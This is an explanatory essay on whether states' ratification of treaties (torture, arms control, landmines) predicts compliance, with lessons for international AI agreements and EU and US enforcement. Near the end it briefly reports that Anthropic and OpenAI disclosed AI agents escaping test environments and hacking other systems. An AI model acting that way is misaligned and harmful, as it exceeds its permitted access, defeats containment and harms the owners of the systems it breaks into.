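A signature can also predict torture without causing it. The heaviest torturers may sign, torture a little less than before and still torture more than everyone else. The small fall on Hathaway's scale is consistent with this. But Hollyer and Rosendorff report that the political scientist Daniel Hill matched ratifiers with similar states that had not ratified, and found that ratifying the torture convention was associated with worse treatment of citizens. Lupu, who also matched states on their past treaty choices, found no detectable effect.

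### Signing for aid or praise

*Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons, 2015) found almost no evidence that states received more aid, trade, investment or public praise after ratifying four major human rights treaties. It was the first study to test a simpler explanation for signing, which many scholars had assumed, that governments such as poor dictatorships sign because other governments reward them.

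This makes sense from the donors' side, since a government that wants to reduce torture has little reason to pay a torturer for a signature. It is less clear evidence of why governments signed, because a dictator may sign in the hope of aid that never arrives, and Nielsen and Simmons measured what states received rather than what they expected. But that hope should fade as rulers see others sign and get nothing. A government might also sign to keep aid it already had, which would not show up as an increase.

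If foreign governments give an insincere state almost nothing for signing, the benefit has to come from somewhere else. Nielsen told MIT News in 2014 that he thought domestic politics mattered much more, and that semi-autocratic leaders may sign to appease a growing opposition without giving up power, which is close to Vreeland's view.

### Have monitors become stricter?

All of these studies depend on torture scores that researchers compile from annual reports, mainly by the US State Department and Amnesty International. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), the political scientist Christopher Fariss argues that the reports have become stricter because monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A country that behaves as it did twenty years ago can therefore get a worse score.

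This makes treaties look worse than they are, because states accumulate memberships over time. Suppose torture never changes anywhere, but monitors score every country 3 for five years and then 3.5 for the next five. Half the countries ratify a treaty at the midpoint. Their years of membership all score 3.5, while the remaining country-years average about 3.2, so the treaty appears to go with more torture.

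Fariss combined many sources into a single estimate of how far each government respected its citizens' physical safety. He assumed that the standard used in the annual reports could change over time, but that the standard for records of large-scale killing stayed constant. The corrected scores show that respect for human rights has improved, and that ratifying the torture convention is associated with better practices.

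That seriously weakens the claim that ratifiers in general behave worse. But it does not show that the convention made them behave better, since a country that is becoming more democratic may both ratify and stop torturing. The correction also relies heavily on data about killings. If governments killed fewer opponents but kept torturing prisoners, the corrected scores would overstate how much torture had declined.

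Fariss's objection is less of a problem for the finding about dictatorships. When Hollyer and Rosendorff compared future signatories with other autocracies, they dropped the years after signing. The signatories' scores therefore came on average from earlier years, when monitors were more lenient. Correcting for stricter standards should, if anything, make the future signatories look worse than the other autocracies. Vreeland's estimates cover only 12 years and mostly compare dictatorships at the same point in time, so a change that affected all countries equally would have little effect on them.

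Another worry is that monitors may examine a country more closely because it has joined. Hollyer and Rosendorff raise this possibility but know of no evidence for it. Vreeland cites Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, who found that the State Department's reporting on torture did not change after governments joined the convention.

### Which motives could apply to AI

Both explanations for insincere signing involve an audience at home. Torture mostly harms a government's own citizens, so foreign governments lose little when another state breaks its promise. As Hug and Wegmann (2012) point out, they also cannot threaten to break the treaty in return, as they could with a trade agreement, because torturing their own citizens would not punish the violator.

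An agreement to limit dangerous AI systems would differ from a human rights treaty. A state that secretly exceeded a cap on training runs could gain an advantage over its rivals or expose them to an accident, and they could respond by abandoning the cap themselves. Hollyer and Rosendorff expect states to be more willing to comply with treaties on cross-border problems, because all of them gain from cooperation. But mutual restraint also gives states a reason to sign insincerely that human rights treaties don't, since a state can sign so that its rivals hold back while it carries on, as some governments have done with secret weapons programmes.

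That kind of cheating has to be secret, whereas a signature meant to show resolve frightens opponents only if they expect the government to violate the agreement. Openly defying an AI cap would mainly alert rival governments. The theory also assumes that leaders face a personal penalty after losing office, but the Council of Europe's AI convention has no penalties. Hollyer and Rosendorff's model assumes that repression helps a government stay in power, so they restrict it to autocracies, and it would not explain an American signature. A show of resolve is therefore an unlikely motive for signing an AI agreement.

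Vreeland's explanation is easier to apply to AI agreements. Voters, unions or opposition parties may press a government to do something about AI, and signing a weak agreement is simpler than regulating companies. This could happen in a democracy as well as in a multiparty dictatorship. The explanation is most plausible for agreements like the Council of Europe's, which deal partly with how governments use AI on their own citizens. The torture convention's optional articles suggest a test for such cases. If a government signs an AI agreement but refuses its optional inspections or complaints procedures, its signature is probably only symbolic.

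Foreign rewards may also matter more for AI than they have for human rights. Countries that produce advanced chips or models might make access to them conditional on signing a safety agreement. The failure to find rewards for ratifying human rights treaties is weak evidence about how governments would respond to such an offer.

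## Democracies and autocracies

A democracy's signature may be better evidence of later compliance than a dictatorship's, which can reveal little. Some political scientists argue that democratic leaders face worse consequences than autocrats for breaking a promise and, because they foresee this, join only agreements they expect to keep.

A democracy's signature is informative about its later compliance only if democracies that would keep an agreement are more likely to sign it than those that would break it. This is true even if most democracies keep their agreements. The signature reveals more than an autocracy's only if this difference, measured by the likelihood ratio, is larger among democracies than among autocracies.

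### The price of a broken promise

Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, give the usual reason why breaking a treaty would hurt democracies more than autocracies. A democratic leader needs the support of many people, who can vote the leader out, while a dictator has to satisfy only a small group. Böhmelt and Butkutė accept that most voters may be indifferent to environmental treaties, but assume that voters care about their country's general reputation for keeping its word.

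Arms control gives some reason to doubt that voters punish governments for breaking technical treaties. In December 2010, shortly before the US Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, 83% of Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, cite this poll to explain why they leave voters out of their theory. Journalists or political opponents could still tell voters about a breach when it happened. But if democracies do face stronger pressure than autocracies to keep such treaties, it probably comes mainly from legislators, courts and campaigners.

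Democracy clearly does not prevent abuse. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, counted 1,051 country-years in which observers reported torture in a state that scored at least 6 on a ten-point scale of democracy. Many of these states had not joined the torture convention at the time, so this is not a count of treaty violations. But many democracies had reason to fear joining, so it is possible to test whether they were less likely to join.

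### Which states hold back

Hathaway studied how quickly more than 160 countries ratified three human rights treaties. Her statistical model estimates the chance that a country outside a treaty will ratify it in a given year. If leaders foresee the consequences of a breach, democracies with bad human rights records should ratify more slowly than democracies with good ones, while an autocracy's record should matter less.

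The results mostly fit the prediction. In the most democratic countries, each extra point on a torture scale from 0 to 2 lowered the rate of ratifying the torture convention by roughly 30%. The estimates imply that a full democracy with no reported torture ratified about 2.2 times as fast as one with extensive torture. Among full autocracies, the heavier torturers ratified faster, as they did in Vreeland's data, but that difference could be due to chance.

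The support is uneven. For torture, the effect was statistically clear only in the most democratic states, though it appeared in broader measures of political violence from the middle of the democracy scale upwards. For the covenant on civil and political rights, the expected result appeared in a measure of civil freedom but not in a measure of fair trials. Regimes less than ten years old ratified at two to four times the rate of older ones, perhaps to distance themselves from their predecessors, so some ratifications reflect a regime's age more than its record.

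Accepting the torture convention's two optional complaints articles was a better sign that a state was a democracy with a good record than ratifying the convention was. Among countries with no recorded abuses, each extra point on the democracy scale raised the rate of ratification by 10–17% and the rate of accepting the two articles by about 30–55%.

A forecaster who already knows a country's record learns little from these comparisons. It is more useful to compare two democracies with equally bad records, only one of which ratifies. *Making Promises, Keeping Promises* (Von Stein 2015) examines cases like this using a treaty against child labour. Child labour suits the question because a country can have free elections and still have many working children. Torture and unfair trials are closer to what scholars mean by undemocratic rule, so a link between democracy and good conduct in those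 areas comes partly from the definitions.

Von Stein found that democracies where many children worked often stayed out of the treaty, but those that joined later reduced child labour significantly. Autocracies ratified readily and seldom complied. So when a democracy with a poor record ratified, observers gained evidence about its later compliance that the record alone did not provide.

It is less certain that the treaty caused the improvement. A government that already planned to build schools and inspect employers would have had more reason to ratify. IZA World of Labor's *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* also reports that minimum-age rules usually exempt family businesses and that there is little evidence countries widely enforce them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from other changes, such as rising incomes.

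### Do democracies choose softer agreements?

A government that fears breaking its promises can stay out of a demanding treaty or push for a weaker one. Böhmelt and Butkutė looked for signs of this in 213 environmental treaties that opened to countries worldwide between 1950 and 2000. They classed just under half as "hard law", meaning that the treaty had at least three of these four features: an enforcement mechanism, monitoring, precise targets or rules, and a procedure for settling disputes.

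Treaties with more democratic members were less likely to be hard law. The model's estimated chance of hard law is 64% (90% interval 45–82%) for a treaty with no democratic members and 25% (14–39%) for one with only democratic members.

The dates weaken this result because Böhmelt and Butkutė counted members at the end of 2006 and classified each country by its regime in that year, not in the year it ratified. A state that ratified under a dictatorship in 1975 and later held free elections therefore counts as a democratic member. The data also cannot distinguish democracies that avoided hard treaties from those that softened treaties during negotiations. Böhmelt and Butkutė describe the result as an association, not as proof of a cause.

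If democracies keep their promises because they promise less, the regime-type argument is partly weakened, since signing an easy agreement reveals little about any state's later compliance. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which democracies largely negotiated, would probably count as a soft agreement because it has reporting duties and a disputes clause but no enforcement mechanism or precise targets. Joining a hard agreement on AI would be much stronger evidence that a democracy will comply. But even a hard agreement can require little change in behavior, since a precise and closely monitored cap on training runs can still be too loose to restrain anyone.

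### Promises between enemies

War is a severe test of a treaty because the states bound by it are already fighting each other. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that democracies that had ratified a treaty on wartime conduct were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to the behaviour of autocracies. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to confirming the whole argument.

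Morrow developed the work into a book in 2014. The legal scholar Chilton writes in *Gaming the Laws of War* that the book covers every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, and scores each pair of enemies on nine subjects, such as the treatment of prisoners. Morrow's main explanation is reciprocity. Ratification helps each side know which limits the other accepts, and each observes them as long as the other does. When both sides had ratified, they were more likely to show restraint, but also more likely to retaliate in kind once restraint failed.

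Compliance also depended on how many people could break a rule. Morrow (2009) writes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of the book, that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed and the rules on prisoners have a mixed record. Commanders can keep gas shells locked away, but any soldier can shoot a prisoner. Very large AI training runs are closer to gas in this respect, since few organisations can start one.

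Germany's conduct in the Second World War suggests that regime type and ratification may explain little on their own. Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners of war. About 4% of the Western soldiers it captured died in its camps, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers. Morrow points out that the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties, so Germany and the Soviet Union had no shared expectation of restraint. Nazi racial ideology explains the difference at least as well. Democracies also varied in their conduct, as the Western Allies had ratified the same treaties but were less willing to take prisoners in the Pacific than in Europe. Japan had signed the 1929 convention on prisoners but had not ratified it.

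Morrow found a difference between democracies and autocracies in the data, but Chilton objects that nothing in Morrow's theory of reciprocity predicts it. Chilton's own survey experiment, *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, may connect the theory to the finding. It gives qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. If so, a democracy's ratification is a conditional promise whose value depends on who else has ratified.

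Chilton also concludes from Morrow's theory that pressing reluctant states to ratify makes ratification less informative, as rewards for joining do. Nearly every country has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so membership already reveals little about later compliance.

### The price of the Senate's consent

A democracy may also stay out of a treaty that it would comply with, because its legislature blocks it. In the United States, a president may have to make concessions to win the votes for an arms control treaty.

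Kreps and colleagues explain the problem with a model in which a treaty cuts military spending on both sides. Let *m* be the share of its resources that a country spends on its military, *f* the rival's share, and *g* how much a politician cares about power abroad compared with spending at home. The politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

A hawk has a high *g* and a dove has a low one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut each country's spending to 0.15. A rival that cheats keeps spending 0.25.

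| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawkish senator (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the rival will comply. The president would like to cut spending anyway, and so gains from the treaty and would sign it whether or not the rival will comply. A senator who cannot judge the rival therefore learns nothing about the rival from the president's signature.

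A hawkish expert colleague can solve the problem by endorsing the treaty, and the endorsement is informative even if the president pays for it. Suppose the expert has the same *g* as the senator but also gains 0.15 from denying the other party's president a success. The expert then loses 0.05 by endorsing a safe treaty and 0.175 by endorsing an unsafe one. If the expert accepts a payment of 0.05, other senators can infer that the treaty is safe.

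Kreps and colleagues call this payment the ratification premium. It is usually military spending that the treaty doesn't cover, and dovish presidents pay more.

- **Richard Nixon, 1972.** The Senate approved the first limits on strategic weapons by 88 votes to 2. The administration agreed to fund a new submarine and bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said it was "determined to do anyway".
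- **Jimmy Carter, 1979.** Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on defence, wanted military spending to grow by 4–5% a year in return for supporting the second agreement. Carter had asked for 3% and conceded about 4% in December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter gave up on ratification.
- **George W. Bush, 2002.** The Senate approved a short treaty on nuclear cuts unanimously, although it relied on an older treaty's inspections.
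- **Barack Obama, 2010.** New START was similar, with its own inspections. It passed by 71 votes to 26 after Obama promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons.

Kreps and colleagues chose these four cases to compare, and relations with Moscow were worse in 1979 and 2010 than in 1972 and 2002. The presidents' reputations are therefore not the only possible reason that some had to concede more than others to win ratification. But the cases show that American ratification depends heavily on who is president and what else senators want.

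The United States' failure to ratify an agreement is therefore weak evidence that it intends to cheat. In 1974 Nixon signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. The Senate did not approve it until 1990, when it voted 98 to 0, but the delay was not a sign of bad faith. The United States also stayed broadly within the limits of Carter's unratified agreement until 1986. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a complete ban on nuclear tests, yet the country carried out no test explosions in the following twenty years.

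The concessions a president makes to win ratification also affect what ratification predicts about the state's later behaviour. The United States could comply fully with New START while spending $85 billion on modernising the same kind of weapons. A president who needed the votes of hawks for a limit on civilian AI training might similarly have to promise more money for military AI.

### Changes of government and open exits

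Presidents can avoid the need for a two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement. They may still involve Congress, as Nixon did when he submitted part of the 1972 arms deal with the Soviet Union to both chambers. Kreps and colleagues expect growing polarisation to push Democratic presidents in particular towards executive agreements. Without a Senate vote to show whether an agreement has broad support, observers mainly learn what the current president wants.

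The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Every move after the first followed a change of president. Simmons's *Why Commit?* examined worldwide data on the six core UN human rights treaties and found little evidence that new democracies joined them to bind later governments.

Parliamentary approval does not guarantee that a state will stay in a treaty either. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, and Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland all joined between 2003 and 2012. It required substantial action from at least two of them, as Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines. Russia never joined, and it used mines extensively after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

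In 2025, all five parliaments voted to leave, Finland's by 157 votes to 18. Each government notified the United Nations and waited the required six months. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They were the first countries to leave the treaty.

Their ratifications were a better guide to whether these states would obey the treaty as members than to whether they would remain members. As far as anyone knows, they obeyed it until they left, but an observer who predicted in 2012 that they would still renounce landmines in 2026 would have been wrong. Regime type would not have helped the observer predict the withdrawals, but geography might have. Of the six European NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway has stayed in the treaty.

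The exits support the idea that democracies dislike breaking their word, since all five governments withdrew lawfully. But they count against the stronger claim that democracies sign only agreements they will continue to follow. Ukraine is a harder case because the treaty does not let a country complete its withdrawal during a war, so in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

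The list of exits does not show that democracies are less reliable members than autocracies. Some of the autocracies with the most use for landmines, including Russia and China, never joined, so they could not leave. An autocracy that joined and cheated in secret would not appear on the list.

Forecasts should estimate violation and exit separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose a democracy has a 20% chance of leaving an agreement within ten years because its government changes, and is 95% likely to comply if it stays. The chance that it is still complying after ten years is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. An autocracy that is certain to stay and 76% likely to comply has the same chance. But most of the risk with the democracy is an announced departure, while the only risk with the autocracy is a breach, which it may hide.

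Notice of withdrawal is more useful when it gives other states time to react. When states left the landmine treaty, six months was enough for their neighbours to adjust. The AI convention requires just over three months' notice. In that time, a state could prepare a training run that the rules forbid and start it lawfully on the day its withdrawal took effect.

### Differences among autocracies

Most of these studies place all autocracies in one group or on the lower half of a scale, which hides differences among autocracies that can be as large as the gap between autocracies and democracies. Vreeland found that dictatorships with legal opposition parties signed the torture convention at two to three times the rate of those without. Hathaway's estimates imply that among countries with extensive torture, full democracies and full autocracies ratified it at about the same rate. The two studies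 used different data, so the comparison is rough.

Böhmelt and Butkutė quote a summary that attributes democracies' greater cooperation to accountable leaders, limited freedom to change policy, and transparency. Autocracies share these features to varying degrees. A ruling party whose senior members can remove the leader provides some accountability, and a large bureaucracy makes policy harder to reverse quickly, but a ruler who has eliminated every rival can change course quickly. Security in office also matters. Joining the torture convention was associated with better conduct under leaders who were secure in power, but not under insecure ones.

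### The United States and China

An American president's signature is weak evidence of what the country will do in ten years, because the Senate may refuse consent and the next president may disagree. This applies to the American signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the Biden administration signed four months before it left office. Ratification would be much stronger evidence, since it would show that at least some of the other party's senators accepted the terms, but the country could still withdraw.

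China's ratifications may reveal more about its later compliance than those of the average autocracy, which the average results suggest reveal little. China does not ratify every treaty that might earn it praise. It ratified the torture convention in 1988, but it has never ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998. A government that thought such promises had no consequences would have had little reason to hold back. China also negotiated for 15 years to join the World Trade Organization and rewrote many of its laws to do so, which few insincere applicants would do. These choices suggest that Beijing distinguishes between treaties it can accept and those it cannot.

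China's treaty record comes mostly from a period of more collective leadership. The country abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping now faces fewer checks within the party than his recent predecessors did. If limits on a leader's freedom to change policy make commitments more reliable, that record is a weaker guide to what China will do next.

A failure to ratify can mean different things in the United States and China. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened in September 1996, and neither has ratified it. The public record of the 1999 Senate vote shows that the American president wanted the treaty and the Senate did not. China's legislature does not defy the party leadership, so the leadership almost certainly chose not to ratify. It may want to keep the option of testing, or it may refuse to be bound before the United States is, and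 the missing ratification does not show which.

For an AI agreement between the United States and China, Morrow's results suggest giving less weight to either country's signature alone. Restraint in war was most likely when both sides had ratified and each could respond to the other's violations. Chinese ratification might therefore be weak evidence of later compliance without American ratification, which would depend largely on the Senate.

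## Enforcement inside the state

Foreign governments seldom punish a state for torturing its own citizens, so if the torture convention restrains any state, most of the pressure must come from inside that state. The same may be true of an AI agreement if other states cannot detect a violation or do not want to respond to it. Domestic enforcement is pressure to comply from a state's own courts, legislature, regulators, organised groups and voters. It raises the expected penalty for a violation, so it should both constrain states that sign and screen out states that expect to violate the agreement.

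A court can order a government to stop a violation or pay compensation, but only if someone sues and the treaty has force in domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the country internationally yet be unenforceable in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement it. Legislatures can withhold money and question ministers. Regulators can inspect and fine companies, which matters most when a treaty limits private conduct. Campaign groups find victims, pay lawyers and brief journalists. Voters can remove a government if they learn of the violation and care about it.

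Signing the torture convention may have led to some domestic enforcement in the United States before the treaty was binding. The country signed in 1988 and ratified in 1994. In 1992, Congress passed the Torture Victim Protection Act, which lets victims sue foreign officials who tortured them. Campaigners later founded the Center for Justice and Accountability in San Francisco to bring such cases. *Tenure, Treaties, and Torture* (Conrad and Ritter 2011) reports a senior member of the center's staff as saying that such legislation would probably not have existed without the international commitment. But the act applies to foreign officials, so Congress gave up little of its own government's freedom.

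### Why strong courts can keep states out

Many states ratify the torture convention and torture anyway. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, looked at states that had ratified without reservations between 1987 and 2004. In an average year, 83% of them tortured at least once, and 42% had at least 50 reported cases. In the year they ratified, 81% violated the convention; among democracies, the figure was 78%.

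Powell and Staton argue that a government decides at the same time whether to ratify a treaty against torture and whether to torture, and that both decisions depend on its courts. In their model, a victim can sue only if the state has joined the treaty. Suing costs *d*, and a victim who wins recovers *w*. A victim who thinks the courts are effective with probability *q* will sue only when *qw* is greater than *d*. Where courts are weak, nobody sues, and a government can join without much risk.

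The government weighs three possible losses: *r* from torturing opponents, *p* in standing abroad from staying outside the treaty, and *T*, which is what its opponents could take from it if left alone. With weak courts, every government joins to avoid losing *p*, and it tortures if *T* is greater than *r*. With strong courts, a government would lose too much by joining and then torturing, so it either joins and complies, losing *T*, or stays out and tortures, losing *r* + *p*. The table uses invented values of 20 for *r* and 10 for *p*.

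| Threat from opponents (*T*) | Weak courts | Strong courts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | joins and complies | joins and complies |
| 25 | joins and tortures | joins and complies |
| 50 | joins and tortures | stays out and tortures |

All three governments join when courts are weak, but only the two that comply join when courts are strong. Membership is therefore excellent evidence of compliance under strong courts and no evidence under weak ones. Strong courts also stop the government facing a threat of 25 from torturing. The government under the greatest threat tortures either way, so strong courts only keep it out of the treaty. Wide membership and credible membership therefore conflict, because the institutions that make a signature believable also give some governments a reason not to sign.

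Powell and Staton tested the model on data from 1987 to 2000, estimating ratification and torture together. They used five measures of how effective a country's courts are. One is the share of the country's money that people hold in forms other than cash, on the theory that people trust banks more where courts enforce contracts. On that measure, moving from weak to strong courts lowered the probability that a state had both fully ratified and tortured from 88% to 76%. For systematic torture, meaning at least 50 cases a year, the probability fell from 63% to 44%. Seven of ten such comparisons were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. The 12-point fall could have been anywhere from 2 to 59 points.

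The evidence for the other half of the theory was much weaker. Strong courts should make it more likely that a state both tortures and stays out, but only one of ten comparisons clearly showed this. In that comparison, which used the banking measure, the probability rose from 7% to 16%. Even there, the estimates imply that 83% of torturing states with strong courts would have ratified in full, compared with 93% of those with weak courts, so strong courts keep out few torturing states, if any.

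Powell and Staton point out that if effective courts strongly discouraged ratification, building better courts would shrink the treaty's membership and might do little to make the treaty more effective. If courts have no bearing on ratification, better courts would reduce torture without shrinking membership. Powell and Staton's estimates linked effective courts to less torture in nearly every test.

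A state with strong courts can also ratify a treaty with reservations instead of staying out. The United States attached reservations to the torture convention that tied its duties to what its own constitution already prohibited. Powell and Staton treat this as a form of opting out. Reservations can also reveal which promises a government expected its judges to enforce, so an observer should read them before giving a ratification much weight, especially when the country's courts are independent.

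### What a court can prove

Effective courts still need evidence. In *Best Evidence* (2013), Lupu studied the covenant on civil and political rights between 1981 and 2007, and argued that courts are likely to enforce some of its rights much better than others. Torture usually happens in custody, where officials control the cells and the records and the victim may have no witness. Judges also demand strong proof before they convict an officer. By contrast, a government that closes a newspaper or bans a march acts in public and often leaves a written order.

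The results fitted this argument. Where courts were independent, joining the covenant was associated with better protection of speech, assembly, association and religion, but not with less torture or other physical abuse. This could still be consistent with Powell and Staton, since courts may deter torture by applying ordinary criminal law, with the treaty adding little. It is also unsettled how much independent courts help. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (Chilton and Linos 2021) cites a study of constitutional rights that found no evidence that independent courts improved their protection.

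AI rules would vary in the same way. Anyone who uses a chatbot can check whether it discloses that it is a machine. But a training run that exceeds a cap takes place inside a data centre, and the violator holds the logs, so proving the violation would be more like proving torture than proving censorship. Negotiators could make a cap easier to enforce by requiring developers to keep records and report large runs. A prosecutor who could not prove the size of a run might still prove that the records were missing.

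### Leaders with more urgent worries

A leader may ignore even an effective court. Conrad and Ritter argue that joining a human rights treaty makes lawsuits more likely, which gives the leader a reason to repress less. But they argue that it also encourages citizens to protest, because they expect their demands to succeed, and the protests give the leader a reason to repress more.

In the model, how much repression a leader chooses depends on *D*, how much giving in to protesters would lower the leader's chance of staying in power, and on *c*, the chance that repression leads to costly litigation. The treaty raises *c* by *a* and improves the protesters' prospects by *b*.

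- without the treaty: repression = *D* / (1 + *c*)²
- with the treaty: repression = *b* + *D* / (1 + *c* + *a*)²

Suppose giving in would halve any leader's chance of staying in power, and *c* is 0.2, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02. For a leader with a 90% chance of staying in power, *D* is 0.45, and joining the treaty reduces repression from 0.31 to 0.29. For a leader with a 20% chance, *D* is 0.10, and joining raises repression from 0.07 to 0.08. The secure leader represses more to begin with because he or she has more to lose, but only the secure leader represses less after joining. Court cases can take years, so an insecure leader may lose power before a judge rules.

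The data on torture partly support this. Conrad and Ritter found the expected improvement under secure leaders but no clear rise in torture under insecure ones. They used von Stein's selection model without the marker that Simmons and Hopkins had criticised, so their result avoids that flaw. It still depends on assumptions about hidden causes. Few leaders in the data were really insecure, since most were unlikely to lose office in any given year.

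Competition over AI could distract a leader from the courts in much the same way. A president who believes that a rival is months from a decisive advantage will probably worry more about that than about litigation. If so, domestic enforcement of an AI agreement would be weakest when the leader was most tempted to break it.

### Do voters punish a broken treaty?

Researchers have tested how treaties affect public opinion mainly through survey experiments. They ask people about a policy and tell a randomly chosen group that it would violate international law. In early experiments, Michael Tomz (2008) found that people were far more likely to oppose a policy when they learned that it was illegal.

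Chilton and Linos reviewed the later tests. Most American studies found that information about international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. The table gives some of the results, with a minus sign where opinion moved away from compliance.

| Policy | Country | Shift towards compliance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barrier that breaks an agreement | United States | 11 |
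| Drone strikes | United States | 6 to 8 |
| Torture | United States | 6 in one study, 2 in another |
| Solitary confinement | United States | 4 |
| Limits on refugees | United States | 9 |
| Limits on refugees | India | 5 |
| Limits on refugees | Australia | 3 |
| Refugee policy | Turkey | −6 |
| Repression of opposition groups | India | 8 |
| Repression of opposition groups | Argentina | 0 |
| Repression of opposition groups | Israel | −4 |

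The 2-point result for torture and the Australian result were too small to distinguish from chance. The negative results come from countries where international law was already a partisan or nationalist issue. This is a reason to doubt that voters would enforce an AI agreement between rivals, because a government could easily present the agreement as a foreign attempt to hold the country back.

A 10-point effect could decide an election if every voter heard and cared about the violation. In these experiments the researcher supplies the information, but most Americans had heard little or nothing about New START shortly before the Senate voted on it. If a fifth of voters hear of a violation and support among them falls by 10 points, the government loses 2 points overall. Many of those voters will care more about prices or jobs. Chilton and Linos stress that researchers have little evidence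 on how often such shifts in opinion change policy.

Some experiments may understate the effect, because people who already know that torture is illegal learn nothing from being told. In one experiment, civilians responded to information about the law but military veterans did not, perhaps because their training had covered it. This problem should be smaller for a new, technical AI rule.

It is also unclear whether people object to the broken promise or to the conduct. In the experiment on solitary confinement, follow-up questions gave no sign that respondents had changed their minds because they valued keeping commitments. They had become more likely to think that the United States was falling short of international standards. Nonbinding recommendations from the United Nations have also moved American opinion by 10 points or more. If voters react mainly to the standard, a government that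 never signed the agreement could face much the same criticism as one that did.

People may care more about a broken promise when another country breaks it than when their own does. In an American experiment on climate change, support for trade sanctions on a polluting country was 14 points higher if that country had broken a treaty. This suggests that signing an AI agreement could matter more to voters in rival countries than to voters at home.

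*Strategies of Contestation*, a survey experiment on torture, trade and chemical weapons, found that a government accused of a violation can reduce the backlash through its response, although its supporters' views on foreign policy limit what it can say. A government accused of breaking an AI rule could dispute, for example, how to count a training run or whether a model is dangerous, and voters could find it hard to tell who was right.

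### A regulator that can fine the developer

Companies build most advanced AI systems, so a state can keep an AI agreement only if it can control those companies. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, unusually direct powers to supervise developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

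The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

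The fine alone may not deter a large company. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €1 billion by skipping a safety test. The maximum fine is €600 million, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. If the EU accounted for a quarter of the company's turnover, exclusion from the European market would cost it €5 billion a year in sales. But exclusion would also deprive European businesses of the model, so the Commission might hesitate to order it.

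An early test of enforcement may be close. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission, the strongest AI regulator among the signatories of the Council of Europe's convention, has little power over some of the riskiest work.

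The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, not from the convention. If the EU weakened the act, a campaign group would struggle to use the convention to stop it. Agreements the EU has concluded bind its institutions, but the Court of Justice generally tests EU laws against a treaty only if the relevant provisions are precise and unconditional. The convention's duties to take "appropriate" measures probably do not meet that standard.

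### When the state is the developer

The people who can stop a company from breaking an AI agreement often cannot stop the government from breaking it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For other systems, each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public bodies. The EU's data protection supervisor can fine EU institutions, but only up to €1.5 million, which taxpayers would ultimately pay.

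| | If a company breaks the rule | If the government breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can inspect, fine and restrict sales | Courts and parliaments can act, but military systems fall outside the AI Act |
| United States | Federal agencies, state prosecutors and private plaintiffs can act | Congress can investigate and cut funds, while courts often defer on national security |
| China | Regulators can quickly suspend a service | Only the party leadership can overrule the government |

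The United States relies heavily on general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, its consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include breaking a published safety promise. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for those companies. People who are harmed can also sue, and damages could be much larger.

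Suing the American government over a secret AI programme would be much harder. The plaintiff would have to know that the programme existed, show a personal injury and overcome the government's right to withhold state secrets. Amir Meshal, an American citizen, sued federal agents who he said had detained and threatened him in Africa in 2007. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2015 because Congress had not authorised such claims over terrorism investigations abroad. Congress would be a more promising check on a military AI programme, since its committees can see classified budgets, but members who wanted the programme would have little reason to expose it.

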